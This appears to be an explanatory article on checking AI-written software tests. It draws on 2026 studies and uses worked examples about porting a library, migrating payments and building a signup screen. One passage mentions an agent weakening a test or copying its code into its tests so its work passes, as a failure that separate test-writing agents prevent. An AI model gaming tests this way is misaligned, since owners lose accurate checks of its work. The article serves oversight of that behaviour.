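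A test that records a misunderstanding can still catch later regressions. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) judged tests largely by how well they catch regressions, and found Claude's no weaker than human-written ones on four measures. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written tests in open-source projects, and found that the AI-written tests covered a wider variety of unusual cases, but more of their checks were vague and they gave inconsistent results more often.

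### Separate test writers

One remedy is to have a different agent write the tests without seeing the code they will check. In *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a test-writing agent sees only the bug report and the unrepaired program. The harness accepts its test only if the unrepaired program fails it. A second agent then repairs the program but can't change the test.

The results on SWE-bench Verified depended on which model wrote the tests. The repair agent, based on a small Qwen model, solved 61.2% of tasks without these tests, 57.3% with tests from the same Qwen model, and 65.3% with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6. Only 22.2% of the Qwen model's attempts produced a test that failed on the buggy program and passed on the correct one, so the repair agent was often trying to pass faulty tests.

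Tao and colleagues then trained one copy of the Qwen model to write tests and another to repair programs. The test writer's success rate rose to 62.2%, and together the two agents solved 72.6% of tasks. Without the tests, the trained repair agent solved 68.3%, so the tests added about four points, though the full system also used more computing power.

Having separate agents write the code and the tests stops an agent from copying its code into its tests or weakening a test to make the code pass. But both agents can still misread the request in the same way, and then only the owners can point out the mistake.

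### Having people review the tests

A person can often judge an example more easily than code. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. For a program that converts durations to seconds, it might ask whether "1:30" should give 5,400. The user's answer eliminates some of the programs and becomes a permanent test. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that people judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The original study, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), had only 15 participants and used short programming problems.

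Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, extended the idea to features in an existing program. Their agent asks yes-or-no questions about the design and writes a group of tests for each decision. In one example, a programmer is building a website for reviewing conference papers. When the agent asks about hiding reviewers' names from authors, he remembers to hide authors' names from reviewers as well. In a study with 14 programmers, participants understood the finished code more accurately than when they used an ordinary planning agent.

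Reviewers make mistakes too. Lahiri describes a formal specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. Experts had rated it "strong", but a function that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated check that tried wrong outputs found the gap.

It helps to keep the tests short and readable. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, summarises a proposal by Matteo Vaccari to store the tests that matter to customers as data instead of code, which also makes it easier to stop agents from changing them. For the duration function, the data could be a table that its owners can check without knowing any programming:

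```
What the user types    Seconds
1h30m                  5400
1:30                   5400
90m1h                  9000
1h30                   error
```

### Judging a task before delegating it

Four questions help to decide how much of a job a team can hand over.

1. Can the team get right answers for new inputs? If an old program or a trusted simple version can supply them, the agent can check its work as often as it likes. If only a person can, that person should make the main decisions before the agent starts.
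2. How many inserted faults do the tests catch? This is the mutation score, and it is more informative than the number of tests. In the benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), which checks whether agents' tests catch deliberately broken code, better models wrote fewer but more precise tests.
3. Has the team kept some tests hidden from the agent? If not, it can hold some back or generate new ones after the agent has finished.
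4. What would an undetected error cost? The answer depends on how many people it would affect, how soon they would notice and whether the team could undo the damage.

The first question matters most. If the expected answers are wrong, the tests can catch every inserted fault and still approve the wrong program.

A team that wants to port a library for reading calendar files from Python to Rust can delegate nearly the whole job to an AI agent. The team can run the Python version to get the right answer for any file. It inserts faults into that version and, where it can, adds tests for those that the existing tests miss. After the agent has finished, the team runs 30,000 new files through both versions. If the files are a random sample of real use and all the results match, the failure rate is probably below one in 10,000. Most errors would be inconvenient rather than disastrous, and users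 could go back to the Python version.

Moving a payment system to a new language looks similar, because the old system supplies the right answers, but errors cost far more. Suppose the system handles two million payments a month and the new version matches the old one on 300,000 randomly chosen past payments. By the 3/n rule, up to 20 payments a month could still be wrong. A random sample also includes few payments of rare kinds. At Fowler's retreat, people from the financial industry described the complexity of selling one product in several jurisdictions, each with its own rules. If a jurisdiction accounts for one payment in 100,000, the sample contains only about three from it.

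The team should therefore test each jurisdiction separately and add cases missing from a log of completed payments, such as a connection that fails halfway through. It can then run the old and new systems on live payments for several months while only the old one moves money. An agent can write most of the code, but people should investigate every difference between the two systems' results and decide when to switch.

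A new onboarding screen, the first thing a new user sees, has no old version that defines success. Tests can check that the buttons work and that the program saves what users enter. The team can insert faults into those parts and hide some of the tests, but it can't insert a fault such as "asks for a phone number too early" unless it knows how early is too early. An agent can build several versions, and the team can choose one or two to try on real users.

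A bad signup screen is easy to withdraw, and showing it to fewer people at first limits the loss. If 2,000 people sign up each week and the new screen makes an extra 5% of them give up, showing it to everyone loses 100 people a week, while showing it to a tenth of them loses 10. A mistake in a box that asks for consent to share personal data is more serious, because it could break the law and the company can't take back data it has already shared. A person should write the rules for that box and review its tests, even if an agent builds the rest of the screen.
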